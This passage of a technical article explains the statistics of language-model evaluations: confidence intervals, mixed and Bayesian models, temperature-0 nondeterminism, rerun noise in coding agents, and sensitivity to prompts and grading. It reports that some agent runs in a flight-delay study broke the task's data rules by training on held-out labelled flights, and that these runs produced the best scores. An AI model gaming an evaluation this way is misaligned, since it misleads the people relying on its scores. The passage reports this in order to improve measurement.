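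A grouping adds uncertainty, and so calls for a correction, only if another version of the eval could have contained different groups. Qiu also grouped the mathematics set MATH-500 by subject and difficulty, and the formula seemed to work well. But when every draw had the same mix of subjects and levels, the ordinary intervals needed no widening. When groups have no labels, Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning.

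### Few questions and extreme scores

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that the score follows a bell curve whose width can be estimated from the score itself. How good the approximation is depends on the model's true accuracy as well as the number of questions. With 30 independent questions, under the binomial distribution, a 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 96% of the time if that accuracy is 50%, but only 81% of the time if it is 90% and 45% of the time if it is 98%. A model with 98% accuracy gets all 30 questions right more than half the time, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

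Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal approximation for evals with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 evals of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives figures for smaller evals, using simulated scores and small samples of real benchmark results. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value for the normal approximation and for an alternative, the Wilson interval.

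| Questions | Normal, simulated scores | Wilson, simulated scores | Normal, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The normal method does worse on Arawjo's simulated scores than on the real ones, probably because seven of the twelve simulated accuracies were at most 10% or at least 90%. This suggests that 100 questions are often enough for the normal method, but not when a model's accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Bootstrapping individual questions does not solve this problem. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage was almost identical to the normal method's, partly because every resample of a perfect score is also perfect.

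Suppose a model answers 28 of 30 independent questions correctly, a score of 93.3%. Four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Normal | 84.4% to 102.3% |
| Wilson | 78.7% to 98.2% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 77.9% to 99.2% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely beforehand | 78.6% to 98.0% |

The normal interval includes impossible values, but its lower end is the more misleading part. Consider whether the true accuracy could be 80%. The normal method uses the standard error at the observed score, 4.6 points, which puts 80% nearly three standard errors away and rules it out. But if the true accuracy were 80%, the standard error would be 7.3 points, and a score of 93.3% would be only 1.8 standard errors from it. The Wilson interval applies this second test to every possible accuracy and keeps those within 1.96 standard errors. The resulting formula is

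(28 + 1.92) / (30 + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(30 × 0.933 × 0.067 + 0.96) / (30 + 3.84),

or 88.4% plus or minus 9.7 points. The centre is the score the model would have with about two more right answers and two more wrong ones.

The exact method uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would get 28 or more right 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which a model would get 28 or fewer right 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually gives more, so the intervals are wider than necessary. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally plausible, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 29 and 3 (one more than the numbers of right and wrong answers), and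 the interval is its middle 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both had close to the right coverage at every question-set size. Their main test favours the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumes. When they simulated models that mostly do well or mostly do badly, the Bayesian intervals generally contained the true accuracy at least as often as the normal-approximation intervals did.

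For a single right-or-wrong score on independent questions, the Wilson interval is a sensible default at any size. SciPy, a standard Python library, includes it. For recipe A's 82 out of 164, it agrees with the normal interval to within 0.1 points at each end. Arawjo recommends a different interval for partial-credit scores. None of these methods corrects for grouped questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evals with such questions, even clustered standard errors fell short of 95% coverage, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups reached it.

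### Modelling every answer

Such a model describes the chance that a given language model answers a given question correctly. It can use data that a single average leaves out, such as how other language models did on the same questions. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version has three parts:

logit(p) = baseline + model effect + question effect.

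The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 90% becomes 2.2. Adding effects on this scale can never push a probability below 0 or above 1. The same advantage also raises a probability less when it is already close to 100%. A model effect 0.5 higher raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%.

The analyst estimates a separate effect for each language model. The question set is supposed to represent a wider population, so the analyst assumes that question effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and uses the answers to estimate its standard deviation. Statisticians call the separately estimated effects fixed and the question effects random, and a mixed model has both. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the distribution of question effects. If a language model has a 73% chance of answering a question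 of average difficulty correctly and the question effects have a standard deviation of 2, its generalized accuracy is about 65%.

A statistical model can include extra terms for groups of related answers. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which had language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, used fixed effects for the language models and the questions and a random effect for each paper. The random effect accounted for correlation between answers about the same paper, which could otherwise have made the results look more precise than they were.

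NIST tested its approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. Part of the narrowing comes from the mixed models' assumptions, so the intervals are reliable only if those assumptions roughly hold.

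The mixed models also separate the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Their results varied more between questions on Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about small tables, and more between attempts on Formal Fallacies, which tests logic. Extra attempts would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, which depends more on the number of questions.

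### HiBayES and the effect of priors

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a Bayesian framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the same principle. It groups questions into subject areas and subject areas into broader domains. Each level has its own distribution, and every estimated quantity needs a prior. Through partial pooling, the estimate for a small subject area also uses data from related areas. If an area has only ten questions and an unusually high score, its estimate moves towards the domain average, while the estimate for an area with thousands of questions barely changes.

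In the simplest HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates its score at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues describe ordinary standard errors as misleadingly narrow here, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval. Ordinary 95% intervals would be almost the same as theirs, at 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. With this many independent questions, the more elaborate model does not improve the estimate in either domain.

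HiBayES does change the overall score, putting it halfway between the scores for the two domains. Counting every question equally gives 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The HiBayES result amounts to weighting the domains equally, which a developer can also do by averaging the two domain scores.

The framework should help most when data are scarce, but that is also when the priors matter most. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior gives a 95% probability that the spread between domains is less than 0.2 on the logit scale, but the two domains were 1.8 apart. Thousands of answers were enough to override the prior. With only twenty answers in each domain, it would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together and hidden a real difference.

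Luettgau and colleagues' example with GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, is a stronger case for modelling. Four language models made 11,650 attempts at 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Most tasks were nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and a standard binomial model fits that pattern badly. The researchers therefore tried a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the beta-binomial model scored better than the binomial on a measure of how well a model would predict new data.

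*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later used HiBayES to test how much estimates change when data are scarce. The HiBayES estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. But a strong prior keeps estimates stable whether or not the prior is right, so stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

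### Checking a model's assumptions

The model above assumes that question effects follow a bell curve. Two separate humps in a plot of the estimated effects, as in GAIA, suggest that they don't. A more general check is to simulate new results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. If the real data contain 60 tasks that a language model failed on all ten attempts and the simulations typically contain 20, the fitted model is wrong in a way that affects its intervals.

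It also assumes that the relative difficulty of the questions is the same for every language model. Contamination breaks this assumption by making leaked questions unusually easy for one model alone. The analyst can look for questions that a weak model solves but stronger ones fail. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the estimated difficulty of questions and the difficulty their writers had assigned. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the writers' labels may be inaccurate.

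Bayesian models need two further checks. The first is to refit the model with wider priors and report any conclusion that changes. The second is to compare the chains, which are the independent runs, usually several, in which the fitting software randomly samples plausible values. The chains should agree, and R-hat, the usual measure of agreement, should be very close to 1.

Very small evals limit all of these methods. Arawjo notes that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples, and that the NIST authors themselves warn that very small benchmarks make any non-Bayesian method less useful. A reader who sees only a published interval can at least compare it with the Wilson interval for the same score. If the published interval is much narrower, the extra precision must come from repeated attempts, other models' results or assumptions, and the authors should say which. No check on the data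 can show that the questions represent the wider population, because the data contain only the questions somebody chose.

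## Repeating an evaluation of the same model

The check on B's lead over A that takes the least compute is to run HumanEval again on the same two models, without retraining either. If A's model solves 82 problems the first time and 86 the second, B's lead of five problems is much less convincing. A second run reveals generation noise, most of which comes from sampling. Answers still vary when the temperature is set to 0, which is meant to turn sampling off, and this setting can make the measurement worse.

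### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

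Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the varying order of additions to changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software sets the order to suit the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, so other users' traffic can change a model's answer to a HumanEval problem. Engineers often assume that the order varies because a GPU's many processors finish at unpredictable times, but in the article's test, repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU produced exactly the same result every time.

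The rounding differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one case, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but on another run "have" led by 0.01 percentage points (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. Thinking Machines sent a 235-billion-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

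These differences are more likely to affect the result when answers are long. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On one eval, AIME 2024 (30 problems from a US school mathematics competition), the standard deviation across the 12 setups was 9.2 points for a 7-billion-weight model that reasons at length before answering, and 1.7 points for a model of similar size that answers more briefly. Both figures are for BF16, a common 16-bit number format. They fell to zero in the more precise 32-bit format, but that format doubles memory use and running time.

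Another remedy is to keep the order of additions the same at every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers in Thinking Machines' test were identical, though a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

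As with deterministic training, the result then repeats exactly but may not be typical.

### What a lower temperature does to the score

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the developer wants to study the model at the lower temperature. On a true-or-false eval, for example, a model's chances of answering correctly might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model would always get a question right if it previously had more than a 50% chance of doing so, and would always get the other questions wrong. The average would stay at 50% and the generation variance would fall to zero, but the question variance would rise from 1/12 to 1/4.

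Lowering the temperature to 0 doesn't reduce the standard error when the developer samples one answer per question, because the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. With many answers per question, it makes the standard error larger. On 164 questions, repeated sampling at the original temperature could bring the standard error for generalized accuracy down to 2.3 points, but at temperature 0 it stays at 3.9 however many times the developer reruns the eval.

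Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the score. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions, the model averages 67% at the original temperature. Three quarters of the questions have a chance above one half, so the score at temperature 0 is 75%.

When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends scoring the probability the model assigns to the correct token, which removes generation variance without changing the model's behaviour. Otherwise, averaging the scores of several answers per question reduces this variance. In the first example, using two answers instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and using six cuts it by five ninths.

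### Ten runs of each coding agent

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the most thorough measurement of generation noise in agents, using the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and returns their output to it. The team tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They combined each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and ran each combination at the temperature its developers suggest and at 0. They ran every task ten times in each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

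| Agent | Temperature | Average score (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest and highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8 to 32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2 to 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 to 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 to 25.2 |

The 2.2 to 6.0 points given earlier are the gaps between the best and worst of each configuration's ten runs. These gaps grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for other comparisons. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. By the formula used earlier for training seeds, two single runs need to differ by about 2.77 × 1.5 = 4.2 points before rerun noise is no longer a plausible explanation. Many papers claim smaller improvements, of 2 or 3 points, from single runs.

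Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any configuration. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score on nano-agent by 11 points, a much larger shift than in Miller's example and in the opposite direction. Devstral-2 on the same scaffold scored 63.5% at its suggested temperature and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the variation between runs. A comparison made at temperature 0 may therefore not hold at the temperature people use.

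A small difference between two runs grew into different outcomes on a task that required changing the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on nano-agent at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. They diverged at token 94, where the model began to describe searching for the class in one run and checking the source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched one particular file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

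Such splits usually come early. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, in attempts that run to thousands of tokens. Tools give an agent's runs more chances to diverge, since a command that times out on one run and finishes on the next gives the model different text to continue from. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation. This is plausible, but they did not compare tasks by length.

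### Solving a task once and solving it every time

The average over runs estimates pass@1, the probability that an agent solves a task in one attempt. Two further measures describe what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent has solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

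pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. With ten runs and k = 5, a task solved three times has a pass@5 of 92% and a pass^5 of 0. A task solved eight times has a pass@5 of 100% and a pass^5 of 22%.

| Measure | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | Devstral-2, nano-agent |
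|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Solved in some of five attempts but not all | 37.4% | 27.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. If it solved the same 34.4% of tasks on every run, both would be 34.4%. The real agent is between these two cases. It nearly always solves some tasks, nearly always fails many others, and has mixed results on a large group.

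The right measure depends on the use. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and has tests good enough to pick out the attempt that worked, while pass^k suits a company that leaves an agent to handle customers' refunds. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should report variation task by task, because two agents with equal accuracy may fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, which lets its developers study and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. In a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the Princeton researchers ran each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which includes consistency between runs, improved only marginally.

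### One task, 52 runs

A company choosing an agent often cares more about one job of its own than about 500 benchmark tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this case in September 2026 with then-current open models. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts whether US flights will leave late. The researchers scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

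One study ran three agents on each of two models, 52 times per pairing. The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing, which was 0.0107. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would have taken tens of runs of each, and more than a hundred for the closest pairs.

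A larger model from the same family as one of the originals scored 0.0091 higher on average. That difference is more than seven standard errors from zero, so there is little doubt that the larger model was better on this task. Yet a company that ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

High scores also had to be inspected, because ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment, including the seven with the best scores, broke the task's data rules. Some, for instance, trained on labelled flights meant only for checking. With such runs excluded, keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081. A few attempts were therefore enough to get a better program, but ranking the agents would take far more.

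### Thirty mathematics problems

Generation noise is much larger on small evals. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is hard to believe, because if answers are independent, the standard deviation can be at most 9.1 points, which requires a 50% chance of success on every problem. The team also retested a longer list of published models ten times each, and most of the standard deviations on AIME 2024 were between 2 and 9 points, still enough to obscure many reported gains.

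The developers of three models called Open-RS, for example, had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning on AIME and two other mathematics sets. In the retest, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, and the Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the gains was statistically significant. But DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, and it gained 8.0 points on the 2025 problems.

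Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on sets this small, and some recent work uses more. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* samples 32 answers to each problem. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 32 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

### Hardware and resource limits

Repeated runs on one machine may all be shifted by something specific to that machine. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters and found gaps of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over several seeds. Part of this gap is due to chance. An average of ten runs has a standard error of about 2 points on this eval, so the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even if hardware had no effect.

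When a model samples its answers, changing the GPU may add little variation beyond that from sampling again. Yuan and colleagues drew 16 answers per AIME problem from their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in each of six setups, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across setups. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of the same model, which implies 1.6 points for averages of 16 runs on unchanged hardware.

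Resource limits, by contrast, can shift every run's score in the same direction. Anthropic's 6-point gap came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. According to ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), the engineers compared six resource settings. Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. The rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the change in score stayed within the noise. Beyond that point, extra resources let agents solve tasks they had previously failed. Ten runs under one tight limit would produce similar scores and would not show that a looser limit would change them.

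The benchmark's maintainers revised 28 tasks in May to address such problems (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Pass rates rose most where earlier failures had come from outdated software, mismatched resources or badly specified instructions. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits a colleague with experiments to calibrate the resources for a later version.

### Reseeding the evals of an alignment tool

Some evals would give different results even if the model's outputs stayed the same, because the scoring procedure uses random numbers. Researchers often study what happens inside language models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at a time. They hope that each component matches a recognisable concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard quality tests five times on one widely used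 autoencoder, changing only the seed.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (can five components identify an attribute of a text?) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation (can a language model describe what a component responds to?) | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 500 components (does removing components remove a known bias?) | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
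| TPP, 50 components (does removing components affect only the intended concept?) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is 3.93 times the standard deviation, the multiple given earlier for a standard deviation estimated from five runs. For TPP with 50 components, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Scores on the sae-probes test vary far less, probably in part because it averages over 113 datasets, while TPP and SCR use two each.

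Averaging over seeds would make TPP and SCR scores less noisy, but it would not make them reliable measures of quality. With 500 components, both scores fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. Tests that give consistent scores can also fail to distinguish similar variants. Chanin trained four such variants with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures separated them convincingly. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each training seed.

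### The same questions every time

The generation-noise figures in this section all come from repeating a fixed set of questions or tasks, so they omit question-sampling noise, which can be larger. Devstral-2's ten runs on nano-agent have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which corresponds to a generation variance of 500 × 0.011² = 0.06 per task. The total variance at a score of 63.5% is 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.23, which leaves about 0.17 for differences between tasks. Averaging ten runs cuts the standard error for benchmark accuracy from 1.1 points to 0.35, but the standard error for generalized accuracy falls only from 2.2 points to 1.9, assuming the tasks are independent.

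Published error bars do not always make this distinction clear. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data, lists the ten best agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These agents use models from earlier in 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and score between 77.3% and 84.7%. The leader's 95% interval is plus or minus 2.1 points. An interval that narrow would require more than 1,100 independent tasks under the ordinary formula, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89. The interval can therefore reflect little more than the variation between repeated attempts at those tasks.

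A gain that holds up over repeated runs on one set of questions can disappear on new ones. In the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, reinforcement learning with LIMR raised a 7-billion-weight model's average on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%. With ten runs of each model, the standard error of that gain was 1.6 points. On the 30 problems from 2025, the trained model averaged 7.8%, slightly below the original model's 8.7%. The researchers interpret such reversals as overfitting to the older problems, but with 30 problems a year, the choice of questions could also account for some of the difference. Similarly, when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the flight-delay programs on flights from the following year, only a third of their improvement over the original program remained.

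## Varying the prompt and the grader

Rerunning HumanEval doesn't change the prompt or the grading method, and either can favour one recipe. Many details of a prompt don't affect its meaning, such as whether a colon or a line break follows the word "Question", whether options are labelled A to D or 1 to 4, the order of worked examples, and the choice between "write" and "create". People mostly ignore these details, but they can change a language model's answer because the model computes it from the exact tokens.

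Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked inside models of up to 4 billion weights to see what happens when two prompts have the same meaning. An image classifier tends to draw pictures of the same kind of object together as it processes them. In the language models, the internal representations of the two prompts instead began close together and moved apart from layer to layer. For small differences, the change in the log probability of the correct answer is at most

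(how steeply the log probability responds to the representation) × (distance between the two representations).

A growing distance therefore makes a large change possible but not certain. When Liu and Chu made the two representations identical at one layer, the models became less sensitive to wording, which is more direct evidence that the distance matters.

A prompt distorts a comparison only when it moves one model more than the other. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on six multiple-choice evals, with these average scores:

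| Prompt | Qwen3, 8 billion weights (%) | Qwen3, 4 billion weights (%) | Lead of the larger model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5 | 75.7 | +2.8 |
| Five quotation marks added at each end | 62.0 | 68.5 | −6.5 |
| Five line breaks added at each end | 76.9 | 76.1 | +0.8 |

Averaged over these three prompts, the smaller model leads by 1.0 point. On a fourth prompt, padded with spaces, the larger model scores 78.5% and the smaller one 71.8%. Averaged over all four, the larger model leads by 0.9 points. Averaging over prompts therefore can't establish which model is better if the developer can choose the prompts after seeing the scores.

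### Early measurements

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's formatting, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the style of option labels. They kept the worked examples and their order fixed. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The range of ten normally distributed scores is about three standard deviations on average, so a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4.

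Sclar and colleagues also counted how often a change of format reversed the ranking of two Llama 2 models (13 and 70 billion weights). When one model led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. An error bar calculated from the questions doesn't account for this, because it describes a single format.

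*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studied wording on a larger scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. For 25 of the tasks, a language model wrote the paraphrases and people removed the faulty ones, which left roughly 200 per task. The team used Kendall's W to measure how similar the model rankings were across paraphrases. W is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

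On one of the simple tasks, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points and raised a larger model's, from the same family, by 46. Some of the changes in rank among closely matched models might not recur on other questions, since each prompt was tested on only 100. For four OpenAI models, the wording supplied with a benchmark also produced a higher score than the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases.

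### Brittlebench

The models in those studies date from 2023 or earlier. *Brittlebench* (March 2026, revised in October) covers six open models and two commercial ones from 2025. It makes changes that should not alter the correct answer, and an AI judge found that 99.8% of a sample of the riskiest changes kept all the information needed to answer. The table gives the largest loss from any change of each kind, in points averaged over six multiple-choice evals.

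| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Qwen3, 32 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, split or merged words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| An added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

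Typos lowered every model's performance, while paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between nearly tied models, and Romanou and colleagues do not report how often a rerun with no changes would have altered the ranking.

They also split the variance of right-or-wrong answers much as Miller and Wang do, but with prompt variance in place of generation variance. Prompt variance arises because a model gets the same question right under some prompts and wrong under others. It made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

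These shares are upper bounds when models sample their answers, because the team collected only one answer per question and prompt. If a model had an even chance of answering each question correctly, the calculation would attribute all of the variance to the prompt, even if the prompt had no effect. Separating sampling noise from the prompt's effect requires several answers to the same prompt. The shares also depend on which prompt changes the team tested, since harsher changes would raise them.

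The HumanEval results show that a list of prompt changes can be too harsh. Splitting words and similar damage cut the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the broken words into its program, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so the program failed to run even when its logic was correct. A developer comparing recipes A and B would learn little about the models' programming ability from such a prompt.

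### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of the sensitivity comes from prompts that never state the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that explained the task and listed the permitted answers. On MMLU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts (standard deviation 14.4 points) and 57.0% with the full instructions (standard deviation 0.6 points). On a news-sorting task, however, the instructions lowered accuracy.

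Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the variation in results between prompts to scoring. They tested seven models on six evals with 12 prompt templates at temperature 0. They first used conventional scoring, taking the option with the highest probability on multiple-choice evals, and on most of the others extracting an answer and comparing it with the correct one. They then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the correct one.

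Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, and it fell to 0.5 with the judge. The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means two templates put the models in the same order.

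| Eval | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the first three rows, switching to a judge changed both how the models answered and how they were graded, because conventional scoring on those evals doesn't use written answers. Those rows therefore can't show the effect of rigid answer matching alone. On MATH, where both methods grade written answers, the judge made no difference. The conventional grader there simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so a careful rule-based grader can be as steady as a language model.

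Individual answers can also change between templates while the average score stays stable. Human graders checked 50 questions per eval under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of them. On the other 48%, whether it was right depended on the template. These changes largely cancel in the average, but they count in full towards the prompt variance that Brittlebench reports.

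This helps explain two very different figures for MMLU. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance in single answers to the prompt. Solomon Messing, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes 2.7% of the variance in the average score to the prompt. Messing also used four sensible prompts instead of damaged ones, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%.

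Messing excluded a fifth prompt that did not ask for a letter, because many of the answers were cut off for length. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. Brittlebench could have a similar problem, since it accepts only a letter inside a special answer tag. With worked examples and added quotation marks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.7%, well below chance, most likely because many of its outputs contained no answer that the scorer could read.

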